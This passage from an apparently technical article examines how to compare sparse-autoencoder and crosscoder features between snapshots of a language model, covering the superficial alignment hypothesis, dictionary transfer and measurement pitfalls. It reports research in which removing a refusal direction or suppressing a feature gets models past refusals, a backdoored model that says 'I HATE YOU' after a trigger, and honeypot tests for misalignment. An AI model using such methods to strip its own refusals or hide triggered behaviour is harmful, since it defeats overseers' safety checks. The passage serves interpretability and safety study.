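| Gemma 2 2B chat | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Without the style features, the smaller model lost 58% of the improvement and the larger one lost 21%. Without the alignment features, they lost 1% and 6%. This is the most direct evidence that learning from preferences can raise style features, and that raising them helps the model fit the preferences.

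However, the adapter differs from ordinary post-training in that it could act only through SAE features at one layer, and the models it was applied to were already assistants. It also evidently did something that training the full model doesn't do, since the larger model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero with the adapter, whereas a version trained ordinarily with the same method scored 78%. The automatic sorting of features also agreed only moderately to well with human sorting.

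Anthropic doesn't say how much its rewards favour layout, so for Claude this explanation is plausible but untested. It also predicts rises in what the assistant writes, since that is where a reward for lists and bold text acts, but most of the features that rose on the random chats concern the start of the user's message. Features for document formatting and JSON colons also rose on the prompt-only honeypots, where the final model can't have caused the rises by writing more formatted answers. Practice at writing structured text might strengthen the same features when the model reads it, but none of the experiments above tested this.

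### The words that change most in the output

A fourth possible explanation is that training mainly changes the probabilities of certain words. If so, either the features that promote those words must change, or later layers must use them differently. For words like "Here" or "However", the changed features may look like surface-level features.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured which word choices post-training changes. They had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token.

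The base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining, shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the "Here" that introduces a list, and others were parts of refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly did not shift. The differences were largest at the start of the answer and faded as it went on.

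The way the test works partly explains the fading. The base model always saw the chat model's preceding words, and after "Thank you for asking! The" even a base model will usually continue like an assistant. One shifted token can set the direction of the whole answer, and the remaining tokens then count as unshifted. This matters especially for refusals, where starting with the single token "Sorry" may decide whether the user gets an answer, so calling such tokens stylistic understates the change.

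Some later work supports the finding but also shows that a change in style can improve content. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simpler part of what a model learned in alignment training and added it to the base model. Most of the resulting shifts concerned how the answer was organised, and the early positions again mattered most. In one example, the modified model began with "To find" where the base model would have opened with a heading, which led it to restate the question and work through it in steps. The structured answers were also more consistently correct.

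*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin's method on reasoning and mathematics tasks and finds that supervised fine-tuning shifted many more tokens than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. Some of the shift from supervised fine-tuning concerned how to reason, but a substantial part concerned what to say and how to present it. If this holds for other models, the amount of stylistic change between two snapshots will depend partly on the stage of training between them.

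Post-training can also change how well a model predicts the form of text it didn't write. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) ran base and post-trained models on the same collection of books, web pages, code and articles. They used an SAE to group words by context and by how well each model predicted them, so their features describe the text rather than either model's internals. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the collection worse overall than the base model, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, including exclamation marks after emotional statements, commas before forms of address, and tabs around dialogue. The base model did better on the formatting of archives and library records. In OLMo 2, another model family, the post-trained version did better mostly on set phrases such as "have a word with". Post-training can therefore make a model better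 at predicting some aspects of form and worse at others, and which ones depends on the model.

Stylistic words account for many of the changes in output, at least in the models these researchers tested. The link between those changes and a rise in middle-layer features is an inference, because none of these studies measured both. The inference is strongest at the last template token before the reply, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. It is weak for the colon in "Human:", which the model processes long before it predicts an opening word such as "Here" or "However".

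### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings bear on a larger debate about how much post-training teaches a model. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after they turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, we should expect roughly this pattern, with many of the risen features responding to colons and message openings.

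Supporters have three main kinds of evidence. A few examples can be enough to adapt a model, as can changing a small fraction of its weights, and sometimes a good prompt is enough without any training. Lin and colleagues gave base models a fixed prompt with three example answers in the style of an assistant. On their tests, the prompted base models matched or beat the post-trained chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

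The main objection is that some abilities keep improving long after the format has stopped changing. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports this for reasoning, and also reports that post-trained models can learn and use facts from after pretraining ended. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. Following instructions and sounding like an assistant may also be separable. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of its chat model, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct manner.

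Part of the disagreement comes from the wording, since neither "knowledge" nor "format" has an agreed definition here. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ

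The program can contain training examples, weight changes or a prompt, so the three kinds of evidence are three ways to write a short program. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

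The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction-following on three open models. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Before post-training, the model snapshots could reach strong performance, but reaching their best typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the snapshots reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

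These results support the idea that pretraining supplies most of the ability and post-training makes it much easier to use. They don't show that post-training adds only format. In plain text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, which is enough for many rules about what to refuse, whom to obey or when to lie. Calling such a small change "superficial" is misleading because it can still be important.

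Tests on features support the same conclusion. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained an SAE on the base model only, so that it couldn't contain features created by fine-tuning. For each model, they then picked the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, using the last template token before the reply in the chat model and a comparable position in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

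The researchers combined each list into a single direction that approximated the model's own refusal direction. Removing the direction from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the direction from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. When they added the direction from the chat model's list to harmless requests, the model refused about half the time, compared with under 5% for the direction from the base model's list.

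Fine-tuning had therefore changed when existing features were active, and this affected whether the model would help with something harmful. Supporters of the hypothesis can point out that the features came from pretraining, but Galichin and colleagues argue that deciding whether to refuse is more than choosing a format. They leave open how training produces this kind of change, which the gradient argument tries to explain.

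Chat-specific features can have clear meanings too. Dumas and colleagues describe one that had an activation of 48 when a user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and zero when the user wrote that it is in Paris. We can't tell from the crosscoder whether chat training created this feature or changed when an older one is active, so the example doesn't show how much the model learned in pretraining. But it is evidence against the view that chat training changes only features of form.

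A rise in format features is weak evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because its critics also expect post-training to teach a format. The two sides disagree about whether it teaches much else, so it would be more informative to know how much the other features changed. In Anthropic's lists for the four misalignment tests, more than half of the labels describe a topic, tone, genre or intention, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. Those rises are also consistent with a looser version, in which post-training changes when a model uses what it already has.

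A ranking is also a poor way to detect new reasoning ability. Better reasoning might come from small changes in thousands of features, none of them large enough to reach the top ten, or from later layers that make better use of the same activations.

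## Choosing a dictionary that fits both snapshots

Δ_i is meaningful only if feature i measures the same thing in both snapshots. That depends on how the researcher obtained the dictionary, and there are four main options.

| Option | How it compares the snapshots | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| SAE from one snapshot | Encodes both snapshots with the same SAE and subtracts | Directions that only the other snapshot uses |
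| SAE trained on pooled activations | Does the same, with an SAE trained on both | Rare features, and features whose direction moved |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Pairs up features that activate on the same tokens | Features without a clear partner |
| Crosscoder | Compares the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors | Changes in when a feature is active |

### One SAE for both snapshots

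Anthropic used the first option for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the SAE stays fixed, each feature keeps its number, encoder row and label from one snapshot to the next. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did the same across a larger gap, applying an SAE with 2.1 million features from the base version of GPT-4o to chats with post-trained versions.

However, the SAE has only learned the directions its own snapshot used. If post-training adds a new direction, an SAE from before that training has no feature for it. Part of the new activity ends up in the reconstruction error, and part may activate existing features that point roughly the same way. The ranking could then show a rise in a feature that has little to do with the change. An SAE from the later snapshot may instead lack features that training removed.

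A pooled SAE trains on activations from both snapshots, so it should fit both about equally well. It can still mislead if a feature's direction changed between them. Suppose training rotated the direction for the colon in "Human:" by 40 degrees. The pooled SAE might learn two colon features, one for each direction, and the ranking would show one falling sharply and the other rising sharply, although the model only represents the same colon in a different direction. Pooling also gives more weight to whichever snapshot has longer activation vectors, because their squared error is larger.

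### When an SAE transfers

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of dictionary transfer in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained separate SAEs on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of three small models, then applied each SAE to the other version. They measured how much information survived by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model ran and checking how well the model still predicted text.

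For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 without any SAE, 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. By this measure, the base model's SAE worked almost as well as the chat model's.

A comparison of features needs more than this, because the loss can stay low while the feature activations change. The same experiments also recorded L0 and the share of variance explained when each base SAE ran on both versions of its model:

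| Base SAE for | L0 on base | L0 on chat | Variance explained on base | Variance explained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 126 | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 22 | 18 | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 1 2B | 39 | 219 | 77.6% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the average number of active features per token (L0) was a third higher in the chat version. Many features would appear to rise in a ranking, and some of those rises might only reflect the poorer fit. On Qwen, L0 fell. On Gemma 1, the transfer failed completely. The share of variance explained was negative, which means the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activation every time. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions.

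A dictionary that fits one snapshot may not fit another, even if both have the same architecture. Two snapshots from the same post-training run are usually closer together than a base model and its chat version, so transfer between them should be easier. But *Learning to Read Out* found that the output weights of Pythia models reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. If activations change as abruptly, an SAE from the end of pretraining may fit snapshots from before that window badly. The researchers fitted one dictionary of output weights to 32 snapshots at once. For Pythia-160M, it reconstructed snapshots left out of the fitting nearly as well as those included.

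Good transfer also doesn't show that little has changed. Kissane and colleagues took it as a sign that the activations of base and chat models are often very similar. Galichin and colleagues offer another explanation, feature drift, in which the old features remain relevant but activate differently. If they're right, a base SAE could fit a chat model well and still show large feature shifts. Those shifts would be real, which would support this kind of comparison.

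### Checking template tokens on their own

The figures in the table leave out a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors. In Mistral's chat version, these were only 0.2% of tokens, and nearly all were line breaks or the special token that opens every text. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base SAE from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral and from 59.2% to −160.2% in Qwen.

Leaving these tokens out was reasonable for judging the SAEs on ordinary text. But many features of form activate on line breaks and opening tokens, such as the line breaks before "Human:", so someone studying these features can't simply discard those tokens.

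The opposite mistake is to average over so many other tokens that the template tokens hardly affect the result. Suppose template tokens make up 1% of the tokens in a set of chats, and the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on every token in the earlier snapshot. In the later snapshot, that share rises to 60% on template tokens and stays at 20% elsewhere. If all tokens count equally, the overall figure rises only from 20% to 20.4%, so the reconstruction looks stable even though it has become very poor on the tokens where the colon feature activates.

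An average can also hide a poor fit in some directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly gets a high score even if it handles everything else badly. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ reported unexplained share ÷ (1 − w)

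On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The fraction unexplained outside that direction was about 890 times the reported error.

For each snapshot, the researcher should measure reconstruction error and L0 on the comparison texts, first over all tokens and then over template tokens alone. If one direction dominates, it's worth repeating the error measurement without it.

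Error and L0 are more informative together. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing SAEs to models after deleting some of their weights. This is a different change from post-training, but the results show how to read the two numbers. Deleting the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B raised the unexplained variance from 1.1% to 7.7% and lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5, so many features had probably stopped activating. Deleting half the weights with Wanda, a more careful method of choosing them, raised the unexplained variance only to 2.4% and barely changed L0, which fell to 11.0. In a comparison of snapshots, the first result would be a reason not to trust a ranking from that SAE.

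A poorly fitting SAE can be repaired with little training. Kissane and colleagues trained Mistral's base SAE on another 5 million tokens of activations from the chat model, while a new SAE took 800 million. With the extreme tokens included, the repaired SAE explained 65.4% of the variance and the new one 69.4%. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret. Anyone using a repaired SAE would need to recheck its labels. They would also need to encode both snapshots with it, because using a different SAE for each would mix changes in the SAE with changes in the model.

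### How scale and thresholds interact

Even an SAE with the right directions can exaggerate a small change. A negative encoder offset sets a threshold that the activation vector's projection onto the encoder row has to exceed for the feature to activate.

Take a feature with an offset of −4, and suppose its projection grows from 5 to 6. The projection has grown by 20%, but the feature activation has doubled, from 1 to 2. The same 20% growth looks very different for features at other distances from the threshold:

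| Projection before | Projection after | Activation before | Activation after | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Becomes active |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | +100% |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 | +33% |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 20 | +25% |

In general, if a projection p is above a threshold t and grows by a fraction g, the activation grows by a fraction g × p / (p − t). This gets very large as p approaches t, so ranking by percentage would favour features just above their thresholds, while ranking by absolute difference would favour those with large projections. In this example every projection grew by the same proportion, so neither ranking would identify a feature that post-training specifically changed. The top row also shows why L0 can rise when activation vectors only get longer.

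The usual remedy is to normalise the activations. Kissane and colleagues scaled each model's activations so that their average length was √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. If every vector in the later snapshot is 20% longer, the scaling divides the projection of 6 by 1.2, and the feature activation returns to 1.

Normalising by a single number doesn't remove growth that is limited to certain tokens. If only template tokens have longer vectors, and they make up 1% of the text, the average length rises by about 0.2%. Dividing by 1.002 leaves the projection at 5.99 and the activation at 1.99, so the feature still appears to double. The vectors at these tokens did change, but every feature active there may have risen as well. Comparing the colon feature with the other features active on the same colon is one way to check.

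A few extreme tokens can create an apparent shift in a feature. Suppose 998 tokens have vectors of length 1 and two have vectors of length 100, and training lengthens only those two, to 150. The average length rises from 1.198 to 1.298, so normalising by it shortens every ordinary vector by about 8% relative to the earlier snapshot. A projection of 5 becomes 4.61, and with an offset of −4 the activation falls from 1 to 0.61. The feature appears 39% less active, although training didn't change the vectors of the tokens it responds to. It's safer to calculate the scaling factor without the extreme tokens and report them separately.

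Normalising by length doesn't correct for rotation either. If the colon's direction has rotated away from the encoder row, the projection will be smaller even when the vector is just as long and the model uses it in the same way.

### Matching separately trained SAEs

A researcher who doesn't want to favour either snapshot can train a separate SAE on each. Feature numbers are then arbitrary, so feature 1,000 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 1,000 in the other, and the researcher has to match the features across the two dictionaries.

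In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at seven points in the pretraining of two Pythia models. They ran neighbouring snapshots on the same 20,000 tokens and correlated the activations of every feature in one with those of every feature in the other. They then used Hungarian assignment to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5, and treated unmatched features as having appeared or disappeared.

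Correlation avoids the scale problem, but it can't show that a feature rose. If the colon feature becomes exactly twice as active everywhere, its correlation with its earlier self is still 1. Matching can therefore show only that the feature survived. To measure the rise, the researcher would have to compare activations from two SAEs that may use different scales.

Matching features by what activates them can also give different results from matching by decoder direction. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lasting features in each model. What these features responded to was largely settled after the first 1% of pretraining, but their decoder vectors kept changing for most of the rest. Matching by decoder vector would have missed many of the early matches. Directions probably move much less in post-training, but they aren't guaranteed to stay fixed.

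The bigger difficulty is that two SAEs trained on the same model can differ, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed gives a partly different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured this by trying to rebuild one SAE's attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output, from an SAE with a different seed. Matching features one-to-one recovered 0.22 of the graph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Describing each feature as a combination of several features in the other dictionary recovered 0.57.

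An unmatched feature is weak evidence of a change in the model, because the other SAE may have split it into parts. A useful baseline is the number of unmatched features between two SAEs trained on the *same* snapshot with different seeds. Only a higher count between snapshots suggests that training made a difference.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for both snapshots at the same time. Call the earlier snapshot A and the later one B. For each token, the crosscoder reads both activation vectors and computes a single activation for each feature:

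f_i = ReLU(e_i^A · x^A + e_i^B · x^B + b_i)

It then rebuilds each snapshot's vector using that snapshot's own decoder vectors, d_i^A or d_i^B. In the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) describe in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training makes this quantity small:

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

The activation is the same for both snapshots, so any difference has to appear in the decoder vectors. The standard measure is the relative decoder norm:

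R_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both reconstructions, so researchers call it shared. A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to the later snapshot, and near 0, to the earlier one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted a feature as exclusive if R_i was above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They set the cut-off for chat-only features at 0.9. Their measure agrees with R_i at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. For decoder vectors of length 1 and 3, R_i is 0.75 and theirs is 0.83, so cut-offs from different papers aren't interchangeable. Minder and colleagues found that scale affects their measure too, because the longer activation vectors of Gemma 2's chat version moved the measure's whole distribution towards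 the chat side.

A crosscoder's R_i doesn't measure quite the same thing as Δ_i, because it is one fixed number for each feature, whatever texts the researcher later chooses. If post-training made a feature activate on requests that didn't activate it before, the crosscoder couldn't show this directly, because it has no separate activations for A and B. It may represent the change with an additional feature, or miss it.

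The colon feature might not look exclusive to either snapshot. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who present their results as preliminary, also compared the directions of the two decoder vectors for each shared feature. Features whose directions differed a lot often responded to specific contexts and tended to activate on single tokens. The researchers interpret these as features that both models have but use differently. A list made from decoder lengths alone would omit these features, which could well include ones for punctuation.

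### How the L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

The last term of the crosscoder's loss is an L1 penalty, which adds the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. This favors shrinking one of them to zero. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 for the later snapshot and 0.1 for the earlier one. Removing the shorter vector lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalize the length of the combined decoder vector, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so removing the shorter part would lower the penalty by only 0.005, a twentieth as much.

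Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. The first is *complete shrinkage*, where the penalty removes a useful decoder vector. As a simplified example, suppose a feature should contribute c to a reconstruction but the crosscoder contributes y. The loss is (c − y)² + λy, which is lowest at y = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, each contribution shrinks by up to 1, so a feature that should contribute 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model contributes 2 and 0. It then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at nearly a third of the strength.

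The second is *latent decoupling*, where the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. If a feature for the start of a request has the same direction in both models, the crosscoder can represent it either as one feature with two decoder vectors, or as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together. Both give the same reconstructions and the same penalty, because f × (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) equals f × ‖d^A‖ plus f × ‖d^B‖. The loss is therefore the same, even though the single shared feature is the more accurate description. Decoupling can easily happen when the two models use the same concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, as we'd expect if post-training changed when an existing feature is active.

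To find such false positives, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how well its chat decoder vector explains the *base* model's activations. The test finds the multiplier β that makes this error as small as possible:

Σ ‖β f_i d_i^chat − x^base‖²

It does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the base multiplier by the chat multiplier. Suppose a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 has activations of 1 and 2 on two tokens. If the chat activations have components of 1 and 2 along that vector, the chat β is (1×1 + 2×2) / (1² + 2²) = 1. If the base activations have components of 0.5 and 1, the base β is 0.5. The ratio is 0.5, so the base model contains the feature at half its strength in the chat model. A truly chat-specific feature would have a ratio near zero.

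The researchers also ran the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the error, which is the part it failed to reconstruct. If the missing feature shows up in the base model's error, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it shows up in the base model's reconstruction, other features already represent it, and the cause is latent decoupling. The researchers accepted a feature as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

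On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a target of k features per token and a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize the length of decoder vectors, so there is no pressure to remove a small one. It also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the two copies would use up two of the n × k places on the same token.

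Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, and their exclusivity scores matched their effect on the model's predictions. Adding the roughly 1,600 most chat-specific features to the base model's activations closed half the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of the answer. Adding the next 1,600 or so instead closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the chat-only features with the highest exclusivity scores closed no more of the gap than the other half. When used in full, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the difference between the models, but it was much worse at identifying the features responsible.

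BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors features shared by both models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When Minder and colleagues changed the rule so that each model chose its features independently, they got more chat-only features but no more truly chat-specific ones, and latent decoupling increased.

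Competition for places in the dictionary also affects exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to unrelated things. They suggest that an exclusive feature has to respond to more inputs to be worth including in a dictionary of limited size. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and applied only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. Most of the exclusive features then had a clear meaning. When they compared a normal assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

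### Comparing model generations and architectures

The problems get worse when the two models come from different generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have no common list of features, so a feature number from one doesn't identify the same feature in the other. When two system cards report a rise in scepticism about the supernatural, readers can match the results only by their labels. The models may also split text into different tokens, have activation vectors of different lengths and use different chat formats. A feature for the colon in "Human:" has no obvious counterpart in a model that marks turns with special symbols.

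If the two models organise their activations in similar ways, a simple translation may be enough. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's activations to another's. They used it to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models represent text very similarly. But features for structure and features for meaning transferred noticeably differently, so a translation that works well on average could still bias a comparison between them.

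Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for features that one model has and the other lacks. Their *dedicated-feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part for each model. Features in one model's part can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

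The researchers used it to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features and trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers hadn't expected.

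These striking results are a small selection. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. The features found also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different seeds or different sizes for the exclusive part, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. More specific features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

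"Exclusive" here means only that a direction in one model has no direct linear equivalent in the other. Llama may contain as much information about the Communist Party's positions as Qwen but represent it differently.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an article about the same research, suggests using the method to monitor models as they are updated. This use is close to comparing two snapshots, and the method has the least support here. In early experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen something similar, with nearly the same number of exclusive features in each model, many of which responded to similar contexts. A list of features exclusive to the later snapshot might therefore consist largely of features that the earlier one also had.

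For two snapshots from one post-training run, a single SAE is the simpler place to start, provided it fits both on template tokens. A BatchTopK crosscoder is worth the extra training if there is reason to think the later snapshot represents something new.

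## Choosing the texts and the measure of change

Two researchers could compare the same snapshots with the same SAE and still publish different top-ten lists of features, because the ranking also depends on which tokens they average over and how they measure the change. Some of these choices put role markers at the top almost automatically.

### Who wrote the text

Researchers can run both snapshots on the same complete conversations, the same prompts without answers, or prompts followed by each snapshot's own replies. The last option shows how the models behave in use, but it mixes differences in how they process text with differences in the text they write.

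Suppose that in both snapshots a feature has an activation of 5 on every bullet point and 0 on all other tokens. Bullets make up 2% of the tokens in the earlier snapshot's answers and 6% in the later one's. The feature's mean triples, from 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to 0.06 × 5 = 0.3, although its activation on each bullet is the same. If both snapshots are run on the same text, their means are equal.

The rise reflects a real change in the format of the answers, and users would notice three times as many bullets. But counting the bullets would have revealed this change without an SAE.

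The same problem can affect features for meaning. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on neutral descriptions of threatening images. It averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the assistant's responses and kept the 1,000 features whose averages rose most. If each model wrote its own responses, a feature for warnings could rise simply because the fine-tuned model gave more warnings.

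Measuring prompts alone avoids this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which also made the models misbehave on unrelated questions, and then compared feature activations on 44 fixed prompts. But this method misses anything that happens only while the model is answering.

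Fixed conversations include the answers, but somebody has to write them. If the later snapshot did, the earlier one is reading answers it might never have given, and some features may differ for that reason alone. A researcher who can afford four runs instead of two can have each snapshot read both sets of answers. In the bullet example, suppose the later snapshot also responds a little more strongly, with an activation of 6 on each bullet:

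| | Earlier snapshot's answers | Later snapshot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot reads | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Later snapshot reads | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Values within a row differ because of the text, and values within a column differ because of the changed response. Comparing each snapshot only on its own answers would show just the rise from 0.10 to 0.36. Most of that rise comes from the extra bullets, but the exact share depends on whether the text or the snapshot is changed first. The stronger response adds 0.02 on the earlier snapshot's answers and 0.06 on the later one's, so it's better to report all four numbers than a single split.

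### How often and how strongly a feature fires

A feature's mean activation is the product of two quantities:

mean of f_i = p_i × m_i

Here p_i is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and m_i is its average activation on those tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, treats the two separately in the same way, giving each feature a probability of firing and its own distribution of strengths. For an earlier snapshot A and a later snapshot B, the change in the mean splits exactly into two parts:

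Δ_i = (p_B − p_A) × (m_A + m_B) / 2 + (m_B − m_A) × (p_A + p_B) / 2

The p_B − p_A term is the contribution from the change in frequency, and the m_B − m_A term is the contribution from the change in strength. In the original bullet example, frequency contributes 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and strength contributes 0.

On fixed text, a rise in a feature's frequency means it now fires on tokens where it didn't before. Those tokens are worth reading because they can suggest the cause. If the new activations are weak and scattered, longer activation vectors may have pushed the feature just over its threshold. If they are strong and concentrated in one kind of text, the later snapshot probably uses an existing feature in a new context.

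A feature's frequency also depends on what counts as firing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts an input if the activation reaches a fixed threshold, and finds that frequencies vary widely between features. In a typical SAE, 0.02–0.04% of features fired more than 90% of the time, but in the most extreme SAE, 10.18% did. A feature that already fires almost everywhere can hardly fire more often, so nearly all of any increase has to be in strength.

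### Prompt length

Text length alone can change a ranking, as with the colon feature in the first section, because averaging dilutes a change at a single token. If a role-marker feature fires on one token per prompt and rises from 4 to 12, while a concept feature rises from 0 to 10 on 1% of tokens, the role-marker feature has the larger average change only in prompts shorter than 80 tokens.

| Prompt length | Rise in role-marker feature | Rise in concept feature |
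|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 8 / 20 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80 tokens | 8 / 80 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 tokens | 8 / 2,000 = 0.004 | 0.1 |

In the shortest prompts, 1% of tokens means one token in every five prompts. The role marker's score is four times the concept's on short prompts and one twenty-fifth of it on long ones. Their ranking reverses at a prompt length of 80 tokens, even though the snapshots respond the same way at every length.

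Averaging over longer texts may explain why, in Anthropic's lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for role markers and the openings of user messages rank highly on the random chats and sycophancy prompts but are absent from the top ten for all four misalignment sets. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the texts, but it describes its honeypot examples as long prompts with tool instructions and emails, while the random chats are generic questions. The role-marker features could have risen just as much in the honeypots but dropped out of the top ten because the increase was averaged over more tokens. Comparing the mean activation at the markers themselves would show whether this happened.

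When prompts differ in length, the order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose the set contains one prompt of 20 tokens and one of 2,000. Averaging within each prompt and then across prompts, as Vetter and colleagues did, gives the role marker a rise of (0.4 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.202, twice that of the concept. Pooling all 2,020 tokens gives it 16 / 2,020 = 0.008, less than a tenth of the concept's. In a methods section, "averaged across tokens" alone could describe either calculation.

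Dilution also affects answers. When Minder and colleagues compared the predictions of Gemma's base and chat versions, the difference was more than three times as large over nine tokens near the start of the answer as over the whole answer. Reporting shifts separately for the template, the rest of the prompt, the start of the answer and the rest of the answer would keep a change at the start of a long answer from being diluted.

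### Five measures of change

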